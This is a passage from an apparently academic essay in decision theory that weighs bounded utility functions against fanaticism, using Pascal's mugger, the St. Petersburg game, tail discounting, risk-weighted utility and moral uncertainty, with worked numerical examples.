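Kosonen gives an example in which the harm is enormous and the benefit trivial. A fair coin decides the outcome of two prospects:

| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
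|---|---|---|
| C | Many unhappy lives | One person gets a lollipop |
| D | A much larger number of unhappy lives | Two people get lollipops |

If the unhappy lives in C already bring utility close enough to its lower limit, D is better than C, because the additional unhappy lives subtract less utility than the second lollipop adds, and the two are equally likely. Kosonen calls this conclusion ethically untenable.

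Suppose a lollipop is worth 10⁻⁷ of a happy life, or about four minutes of one, and an unhappy life is as bad as a happy one is good. With k at 1,000, the second lollipop adds 10⁻¹⁰ to utility on tails. On heads, further unhappy lives can't subtract more than k/(m + k), where m is the number of unhappy lives in C. So once C contains about ten trillion unhappy lives, the agent prefers D no matter how many more D adds. With k at ten billion, C would have to contain about 10²⁷.

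The shape of the curve matters here too. If harms follow the mirror image of the exponential, with k = 1,000, the agent chooses the second lollipop once C contains about 23,000 unhappy lives.

### Free reductions in harm

None of this stops the agent from accepting a free reduction in harm. If the number of deaths falls from y to x, utility rises by

k(y − x)/((x + k)(y + k)),

which is positive. Uncertain reductions raise expected utility for the same reason that uncertain gains do. The argument also covers changes from a harm to a benefit, because the curve rises through zero. A hard floor would fail this test, as a hard cap does for gains.

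The agent may decline to reduce a harm when doing so takes effort. Suppose a rescue requires an effort that lowers the agent's utility by 10⁻⁶, about a thousandth of what the first death subtracts. With k at 1,000, the agent won't make that effort to save one person once the death toll exceeds about 31,000. If a billion people are about to die, it makes the effort only if it can save at least half of them. Saving enough people always justifies the effort, because preventing the whole disaster would return utility to zero. But it is hard to accept a curve that makes an agent least willing to help in the largest disasters.

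### Bounding only goods

An agent could avoid these results by keeping the upper limit but letting harms count in full. Parfit (1984) gives the main reason for doing so in *Reasons and Persons*, where he argues that more uncompensated suffering is always bad and that "this badness never declines".

To respect this claim, the agent must count harms separately from goods. If it applied one function to the total, an extra wretched life would subtract very little in a world that already contained many happy ones, even without a lower limit. So let G be the number of good lives and H the number of wretched ones, and use

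U = G/(G + k) − H/k.

But now a small proportion of wretched lives can make a large population worse than none. Suppose there is one wretched life for every ten billion good ones, a ratio Parfit uses. With k at 1,000, the population has negative utility once it exceeds about ten trillion, because roughly 1,000 wretched lives then outweigh all the good ones.

This asymmetry leads to what Parfit calls the Absurd Conclusion. In his version of the asymmetry, the positive value of quantity has a limit within any period, but the negative value has none. He responds by removing the upper limit. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), he considers views on which each additional good life adds less value, up to some limit. He argues that we can't plausibly apply such a view to bad lives or restrict it to good ones. If he is right, we can't plausibly claim that value has a lower limit,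 or that it has only an upper one. A defender of bounded utility would then have to rely on the difference between value and utility.

Uncertainty makes the asymmetry worse. With k at 1,000, a one-in-ten-billion chance of more than ten trillion wretched lives outweighs any number of good ones. The agent would therefore prefer an empty future to a wonderful one that carried this risk. Beckstead and Thomas add that infinite losses create problems for negative fanatics similar to those that infinite gains create for positive fanatics. Under similar assumptions, any chance of endless suffering, however small, would be worse than the certainty of any finite amount.

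Russell shows that accepting Background Independence may force someone into this position or a more extreme one. He considers the bounded function U(n) = −2⁻ⁿ for n happy lives, which satisfies the principle. An agent with this function prefers one happy life for certain to a coin flip between two and none. Under Background Independence, this preference stays the same if we lower every outcome by one life, so the agent must also prefer no change to a coin flip between one happy life and one unhappy one. We can repeat this step indefinitely, so the curve keeps bending downwards without a lower limit. With this function, a 10⁻²⁰ chance of 67 unhappy lives outweighs any number of happy ones. Russell proves more generally that Background Independence, stochastic dominance and a few other assumptions imply positive fanaticism, negative fanaticism or both.

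### Giving harms a larger scale

An agent that wants protection from both promises and threats needs both limits. The standard axioms also require both, according to Kosonen. But the limits don't have to be equally far from zero. Let harms flatten on a scale K, much larger than k:

U(−x) = −(K/k) × x/(x + K).

The factor K/k makes the first death matter as much as the first life saved. Without it, an agent with k = 1,000 and K = 10 billion would accept a coin flip that saves one person on heads and kills nine million on tails.

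With the factor included, the agent chooses a million certain deaths over an even chance of 2.2 million. It still gives up almost nothing to prevent the mugger's threat. The table shows how the results depend on K, with k at 1,000 throughout:

| Scale for harms, K | Most lives it gives up to stop a threat with probability 10⁻²⁰ | Certain deaths at which it prefers a coin flip on any number | Chance of vast harm that can outweigh any amount of good |
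|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 1,000 | above 1 in 2 |
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10 billion | above 1 in 10 million |
| 10²⁰ | 1 | 10²⁰ | above 1 in 10¹⁷ |
| No lower limit | no maximum | never | any chance |

Setting K at around ten billion seems better than using the mirror image with K at 1,000, because the agent then behaves sensibly in every disaster that could happen to the Earth's present population. The agent is still negatively timid, but only about larger harms.

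As the last column shows, when K is ten billion, the worst possible harm is ten million times as large, in utility, as the greatest possible good. An agent with this function would prefer no future to one with a chance of vast suffering just above one in ten million, however good that future would otherwise be. Raising k as well would reduce this imbalance, but the agent would then give up more for unlikely promises.

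## Weighing a bound against its alternatives

A bound makes an agent turn down some trades that look excellent. That may be worth accepting if agents without a bound have incoherent preferences, and the main evidence that they do comes from gambles with infinitely many possible prizes.

### A game better than all of its prizes

In the modern version of the St. Petersburg game, the player wins a prize with a utility of 2 if the first heads comes on the first toss, 4 if it comes on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Menger showed in 1934 that any unbounded utility function allows such a game, because there is always a prize good enough to provide the next amount of utility. With the logarithm, U(x) = ln(1 + x), prizes of about 6, 54, 2,980 and 8.9 million units have utilities of 2, 4, 8 and 16. With the running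 function, every prize has a utility below 1, so nobody can construct the game.

The game conflicts with the continuity axiom, which requires anything ranked between two prospects to be exactly as good as some mixture of them. A sure payoff with a utility of 1,000 ranks between nothing and the game. A mixture of those two gives the game with probability p and otherwise nothing. If p is zero, the mixture is worse than the sure payoff. If p is 10⁻²⁰, the first 2 × 10²³ prizes alone contribute 2,000 to the mixture's expected utility, so it is better. The mixture is also better at every other p above zero, so no mixture is exactly as good as the sure payoff. Beckstead and Thomas trace this argument to the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1965. An agent with unbounded utility can keep continuity only by restricting it to some gambles, such as those with finitely many outcomes.

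The St. Petersburg game is also better than each of its possible prizes, since every prize is finite. This violates a principle that Beckstead and Thomas call prospect-outcome dominance: if prospect A is better than each possible outcome of prospect B, then A is better than B. If A and B are both the St. Petersburg game, the principle implies that the game is better than itself.

Beckstead and Thomas derive the same result for every fanatic, without assuming expected utility theory. Given any sure payoff, a fanatic prefers a 1/2 chance of some larger prize. They prefer a 1/4 chance of a still larger prize to getting the first prize for certain, and so on, with the chance halving each time. For an agent that is linear in lives and starts from one life, the first four prizes could be 3, 13, 105 and 1,681 lives. A game that offers all these chances together is at least as good as any one of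 them alone. Since each prize is worse than the chance of the next one, the game is better than every prize it offers. Besides fanaticism, the argument assumes transitivity and the weaker part of statewise dominance, which says that a prospect that turns out at least as well in every state is at least as good.

A dealer could exploit these preferences. Suppose the agent holds a ticket for game B and the dealer holds one for an independent game A with the same prizes. Once the agent has played B, the dealer offers A in exchange for the agent's winnings and a small fee. The agent accepts because it prefers A to whatever finite amount B paid. It has now paid to replace its original ticket with an equally good one, and it could have predicted this from the start. After the agent plays A, the dealer can offer a third game on the same terms. This is a money pump, a series of trades that each look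 good to the agent but together leave it worse off.

No real dealer has unlimited prizes. If the largest prize is 2³⁰ units of utility, the game is worth only 31, and the agent will keep any winnings above that. But the problem doesn't depend on a dealer. The agent would do better not to find out what B paid, because knowing the result leads it to give up its winnings and a fee. Russell argues that free information shouldn't make a decision worse in this way.

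These arguments don't quite establish that utility must be bounded. Tarsney notes that, without the continuity axiom, they allow an agent to rank some outcomes as infinitely better than others, as long as utility is bounded within each class. He also cites Goodsell, who constructs a consistent theory with unbounded utility that keeps many core principles of expected utility theory but gives up an infinite version of independence.

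### Infinite payoffs

Fanaticism about finite payoffs also leads to what Beckstead and Thomas call infinity obsession, which is preferring any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite payoff for certain. Suppose an agent would give up a million happy years for a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast but finite number. Infinitely many happy years would be even better, so the agent should also give up the million years for the same chance of those. This argument doesn't assume expected utility either.

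With one further assumption, a fanatic should always choose the higher chance of an infinite payoff and ignore everything finite. The assumption is that A is better than B if it is at least as good supposing some claim is true and better supposing the claim is false. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are almost certain that infinite value is impossible, and can either build a finite utopia or keep looking for a way to achieve infinite value. If they are infinity-obsessed in this way, they will probably spend nearly everything on research. Each failure will make them more confident that the search is hopeless, but it won't give them a reason to stop.

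In our situation the practical effect may be smaller. A flourishing civilisation is more likely to discover infinite value, if any exists, so people obsessed with infinite value may agree with everyone else about protecting the future, though for different reasons. For the obsessed, the main reason not to smoke might be that a longer life gives science more time to find a way to make that life infinitely good.

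### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism begins with a donor who can spend $2,000 either on preventing one death from malaria or on research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. Such computers might one day support infinitely many blissful lives. A fanatic would fund the research even if the donation had only a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making it succeed. An agent with the running function and k set to ten billion lives would fund it only if that chance were above about one in ten billion.

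Wilkinson concedes that the fanatic's choice looks absurd but doubts that our intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as with a rate of one in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies that opposition to fanaticism grows stronger as we reflect, so it is more than a first impression. The experiments show that people confuse small probabilities with each other and with zero. A bounded agent doesn't make that mistake, since it treats a one-in-100 chance of a given prize as exactly 10,000 times as good as a one-in-a-million chance.

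A more serious argument of Wilkinson's appeals to a principle he calls Scale Independence, which says that multiplying every payoff in two prospects by the same number shouldn't change which is better. The running function violates it. With k at 1,000 lives, the agent prefers a 90% chance of saving two people to saving one for certain, but prefers saving 100,000 for certain to a 90% chance of saving 200,000. The preference switches when the choice is between saving 4,000 for certain and a 90% chance of saving 8,000, because both options then have an expected utility of 0.8.

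Wilkinson grants that such a switch makes sense for dollars or apples, since the hundredth apple may be less useful than the first, but he denies this for moral value, because a unit of value always adds one unit. A defender of bounds can answer that the curve describes the agent's attitude to risk, and that k is a number of lives, so the result doesn't depend on the unit used to measure value. Wilkinson objects that the ranking then relies on facts about the outcomes that totalism leaves out. This objection has some force and is another reason to want an independent justification for k.

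An agent that rejects fanaticism but keeps Scale Independence fares no better. Wilkinson shows that, for some pair of probabilities as close together as we like, the agent must judge that no payoff at the lower probability is better than even the smallest payoff at the higher one.

### Premises that conflict

Beckstead and Thomas's case of the two galaxies suggests a general principle Russell calls Separability. If one prospect is better than another, it remains better when we add the same distant prospect to both, even if that prospect is uncertain. Separability implies fanaticism when combined with the simple idea that a much higher chance of many more happy lives is better. But Russell shows that Separability contradicts stochastic dominance if the number of happy lives is all that matters.

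His proof uses the St. Petersburg game again, with prizes in lives. Lottery W pays 2, 4, 8 and so on. Lotteries X and Y also depend on an extra coin:

| Lottery | Extra coin heads; game ends on toss 1, 2, 3 … | Extra coin tails; game ends on toss 1, 2, 3 … |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2, 4, 8 … | 2, 4, 8 … |
| X | 1, 1, 1 … | 3, 7, 15 … |
| Y | 3, 7, 15 … | 1, 1, 1 … |
| X and Y together | 4, 8, 16 … | 4, 8, 16 … |

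X and Y each give a 1/2 chance of one life, a 1/4 chance of three and a 1/8 chance of seven. W gives the same chances of two, four and eight, so it stochastically dominates both. By Separability, W here and W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But in every state, X and Y together produce exactly twice as many lives as W, the same number as two copies of W, so neither combination can be better.

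A fanatic can restrict Separability to prospects with finitely many outcomes. The restricted principle is consistent with stochastic dominance and still supports fanaticism. However, Russell asks what could justify the restriction, since the thought that distant events are irrelevant applies equally to prospects with infinitely many outcomes.

One could instead keep Separability in full and deny that only the total number of lives matters. Russell describes an agent that applies one bounded function to nearby lives and another to distant lives, then adds the results. Distant events then never affect a choice about nearby ones, and the agent isn't fanatical. But suppose both functions are the running function with k at ten billion. Ten billion lives in a nearby galaxy and ten billion in a distant one have a combined utility of 1, while 25 billion in one galaxy and none in the other have 0.71.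 The agent therefore prefers the smaller total, even though it accepts every free addition to either galaxy.

Wilkinson's argument about the ancient Indus Valley has a similar problem. Russell formulates its central premise as Negative Reflection: if X is not better than Y whatever the answer to some question, then X is not better than Y. A fanatic who accepts stochastic dominance has to reject this principle. Suppose X and Y are independent games, each better than all of its own prizes, and the prizes in X are slightly larger than those in Y. X stochastically dominates Y, so it is better. But whichever prize X turns out to give, that prize is finite and so isn't better than Y. Wilkinson's premises are therefore inconsistent, and the argument can't establish fanaticism.

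Any expected utility maximiser with a bounded utility function satisfies both stochastic dominance and Negative Reflection, though the running function violates Background Independence. An agent with a range of scales also violates Negative Reflection. Suppose it has no preference between options P and Q, and still has none when one life is added to P. A prospect that gives P with the extra life on heads and Q on tails stochastically dominates one that gives Q on heads and P on tails. But whichever way the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the two outcomes.

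Russell finds that the general principles count against fanaticism, while restricted versions of them, combined with extra assumptions, support it. He thinks it is too early to be confident in either conclusion. The restricted versions are weaker, so each is easier to accept, but the fanatic has to explain why they should hold only where they cause no contradiction.

### Small shifts in probability

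Tarsney argues that opponents of fanaticism also want something impossible. In most real decisions, the good and bad outcomes are both fairly likely whatever the agent does, and the agent is unlikely to make a difference. A voter, for example, may slightly raise a candidate's chance of winning from about one half. An opponent of fanaticism might therefore hold that a sure improvement always outweighs a small enough shift in probability.

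Suppose an agent thinks that saving one more person for certain outweighs any shift of 1 in 1,000 in the probabilities of outcomes, and that 1,000 states are equally likely. Plan 0 saves 1,001 people in every state. Plan 1 saves one person in state 1 and 1,002 in every other state. Plan 2 saves two people in each of states 1 and 2, and 1,003 in every other state. Each new plan saves one more person than the previous plan in 999 states and 1,000 fewer in the remaining state, so the agent prefers it. But plan 1,000 saves 1,000 people in every state, which is worse than plan 0, so the agent's preferences form a cycle.

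A smaller threshold lengthens the cycle but doesn't remove it. If the agent disregards shifts in probability below 10⁻¹⁵, the cycle has at least 10¹⁵ steps, and a dealer would find it very hard to exploit. An agent with the running function avoids the cycle by refusing some of the steps, so for any choice of k it sometimes values a tiny shift in probability above a sure improvement.

### Ignoring small probabilities

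An agent could keep an unbounded utility function and ignore very unlikely outcomes. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of this old proposal.

Smith argues that no rule for finite agents can demand perfect precision, so if we may ignore outcomes with probability zero, we must also be allowed to ignore those with probability below some small margin. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin too, which would let us ignore probabilities up to twice as large, then three times as large, and eventually any probability. Smith's preferred version also doesn't stop us from giving in to the mugger, because when a gamble has finitely many outcomes, it lets us set the margin below the probability of the least likely one.

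Monton argues from the fact that we live only once. Maximising expected value gives good results over enough repetitions, but nobody lives long enough to repeat a one-in-10²⁶ gamble until it succeeds. Wilkinson answers that many agents make moral choices, so the gambles can give good results across all of them. That requires a great many agents. If eight billion people each took one such gamble independently, the chance that any of them would succeed would be less than one in 10¹⁶.

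The simplest rule, which ignores every outcome with a probability below a fixed cut-off, doesn't work. Suppose the cut-off is one in 100,000 and a coin flip offers ten happy years. If we count the ten years as one outcome, its probability is one half. If we distinguish 100,000 equally likely ways those years could go, each has a probability of one in 200,000, and the agent ignores them all. The rule also makes the agent indifferent to free improvements in the outcomes it ignores. Small risks also add up, so someone who ignores 10,000 independent risks of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of suffering at least one of the losses.

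Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring the extremes of a prospect instead of its unlikely outcomes. Under tail discounting, the agent ignores the best and worst outcomes, up to the cut-off probability at each end, and averages the rest. How finely we divide the outcomes no longer matters. The agent still uses the extremes to break ties, so it accepts free improvements even in the tails.

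But the agent's choices now depend far too much on the cut-off. Beckstead and Thomas call the result threshold timidity, meaning that no payoff with a probability below the cut-off is better than any positive payoff with a probability above it. An agent would rather create one life with a probability just above one in 100,000 than 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it. Slightly above the cut-off, the agent behaves like a fanatic. It will give up the certainty of saving a billion lives for a 0.000011 chance of saving 2 × 10¹⁵, and it will give up the certainty of saving any number of lives for the same chance of a large enough prize.

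Tail discounting also gives little protection when the outcome is already uncertain. Tarsney considers an agent that can slightly reduce a 50% probability of human extinction. The change affects the middle of the distribution, which the agent doesn't ignore. If survival means 10³⁰ future lives, the agent will let almost ten billion people die to reduce the risk by 10⁻²⁰, as a linear agent would.

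Distant events can have the same effect. Suppose a mugger offers a 10⁻²⁰ chance of 10³⁰ extra lives. If nobody else exists, the prize lies in the top tail of the distribution and the agent ignores it. Now suppose there is an independent 50% chance that a remote galaxy, which nobody can affect, contains 10⁴⁰ lives. If the mugger delivers while that galaxy is empty, the result falls in the middle of the distribution, between zero and 10⁴⁰. The agent therefore counts the prize and will give up almost five billion sure lives for the offer, so it is no longer protected from the mugger.

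Tarsney describes a version of discounting that always ranks a sure improvement above a small enough shift. It compares two prospects at each point of their distributions, from worst results to best, and ignores any advantage confined to a narrow enough range. Always ranking the sure improvement higher produces cycles like the one with 1,000 plans.

### Changing the weight of probabilities

Risk-weighted expected utility theory, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed, separates an agent's attitude to risk from its utility function. If a gamble gives y with probability p and otherwise an outcome with zero utility, its value is

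r(p) × U(y),

where r is a risk function that rises from 0 to 1 as p does. A cautious agent might use r(p) = p², which gives a 50% chance a weight of only 25%.

This agent keeps its wallet when a mugger offers a 10⁻²⁰ chance of 10³⁰ units. It gives that chance a weight of 10⁻⁴⁰, so with linear utility the offer is worth only 10⁻⁴⁰ × 10³⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰. If the mugger promises 10⁵⁰ units instead, the offer is worth ten billion. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, r(p) is above zero whenever p is, so a large enough utility can always make up for a small weight. The theory therefore needs a bounded utility function to avoid fanaticism, just as expected utility theory does.

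The bound is also harder to justify in Buchak's theory. A defender of expected utility can say that the bound reflects caution rather than a limit on how good things can be. In Buchak's theory, the risk function already represents caution, so a bound on utility looks like a limit on value itself.

The risk function also doesn't remove the drawbacks of a bound. With k at 1,000 and r(p) = p², the agent won't give up 334 sure lives for a coin flip, however many people the flip might save. Without the risk function, it would refuse every such flip only if at least 1,000 lives were certain. A function that favours risk, such as the square root of p, makes the agent more willing to gamble, but the agent then prefers a coin flip that saves 150 people or nobody to saving 100 for certain.

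### How the alternatives compare

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) explores a more permissive approach that uses stochastic dominance as a general decision theory. If dominance is the only rule, an agent may accept or refuse the mugger's offer whenever neither option dominates the other. With enough background uncertainty, however, dominance yields many of the same verdicts as expected value theory.

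The table assumes that value is linear in lives except where there is a bound, and that all averages are finite:

| Theory | Free improvements | Long odds | Effect of lives the agent can't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear expected utility | Accepts all | Takes any, for a large enough prize | None |
| Running function | Accepts all | Refuses below x/(x + k) | Can change the choice, even if their number is known |
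| Ignoring unlikely outcomes | Misses some | Refuses below the cut-off | Can change the choice if their number is uncertain |
| Tail discounting | Accepts all, some only as tie-breakers | Refuses below the cut-off | Can change the choice if their number is uncertain |
| Risk-weighted utility without a bound | Accepts all | Takes any, for a large enough prize | Can change the choice if their number is uncertain |
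| Stochastic dominance alone | Accepts all | Allows either choice unless one option dominates | Can create dominance if their number is uncertain |

Among the theories that rule out some long-odds gambles, only the running function does so without a sudden change at a cut-off, and it satisfies continuity. It is also the only theory in the table on which a known number of unaffected lives can reverse a choice. Someone who can't accept this reversal has a reason to prefer tail discounting, which leads to threshold timidity, or dominance alone, which often provides no guidance.

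### An agent that isn't sure

Few people who have followed these arguments could be certain that fanaticism is false. Many philosophers think an agent should treat uncertainty between moral theories like any other uncertainty, by maximising expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas show that such an agent is a fanatic if it gives any credence to a fanatical theory.

Their proof uses Harsanyi's theorem, with theories in place of people. Suppose the agent and all the theories it takes seriously rank options by expected utility, and the agent prefers any option that at least one theory ranks higher and none ranks lower. The agent's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with every weight positive. If one of those functions has no upper limit, neither does the sum.

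The unbounded theory needs very little weight. Let k be 1,000 lives, and combine the running function with a linear function that has the same slope at zero:

0.999999 × x/(x + 1,000) + 0.000001 × x/1,000.

The mugger's 10⁻²⁰ chance of 10³⁰ lives adds 10 to expected utility, almost all of it from the linear term, because the running function can't contribute more than 1. The agent will therefore give up nearly nine billion sure lives for the offer, even though it gives the linear function only a millionth of the weight. Reducing that weight further doesn't solve the problem, because the mugger can promise more lives to make up for it.

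A forum post, *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, argues informally that even a one in ten billion chance that fanaticism is true is enough to make someone behave like a fanatic. It also raises the objection that if moral facts are only facts about our preferences, there may be nothing to be uncertain about.

The agent could instead limit the linear theory's contribution. Harsanyi's theorem implies that the agent would then sometimes go against a ranking that all its theories support. Beckstead and Thomas also mention My Favourite Theory, on which the agent follows the theory it finds most probable. This protects an agent that is 51% confident in the running function and 49% confident in the linear one, but if those figures are reversed, the agent gives up almost ten billion lives to the mugger.
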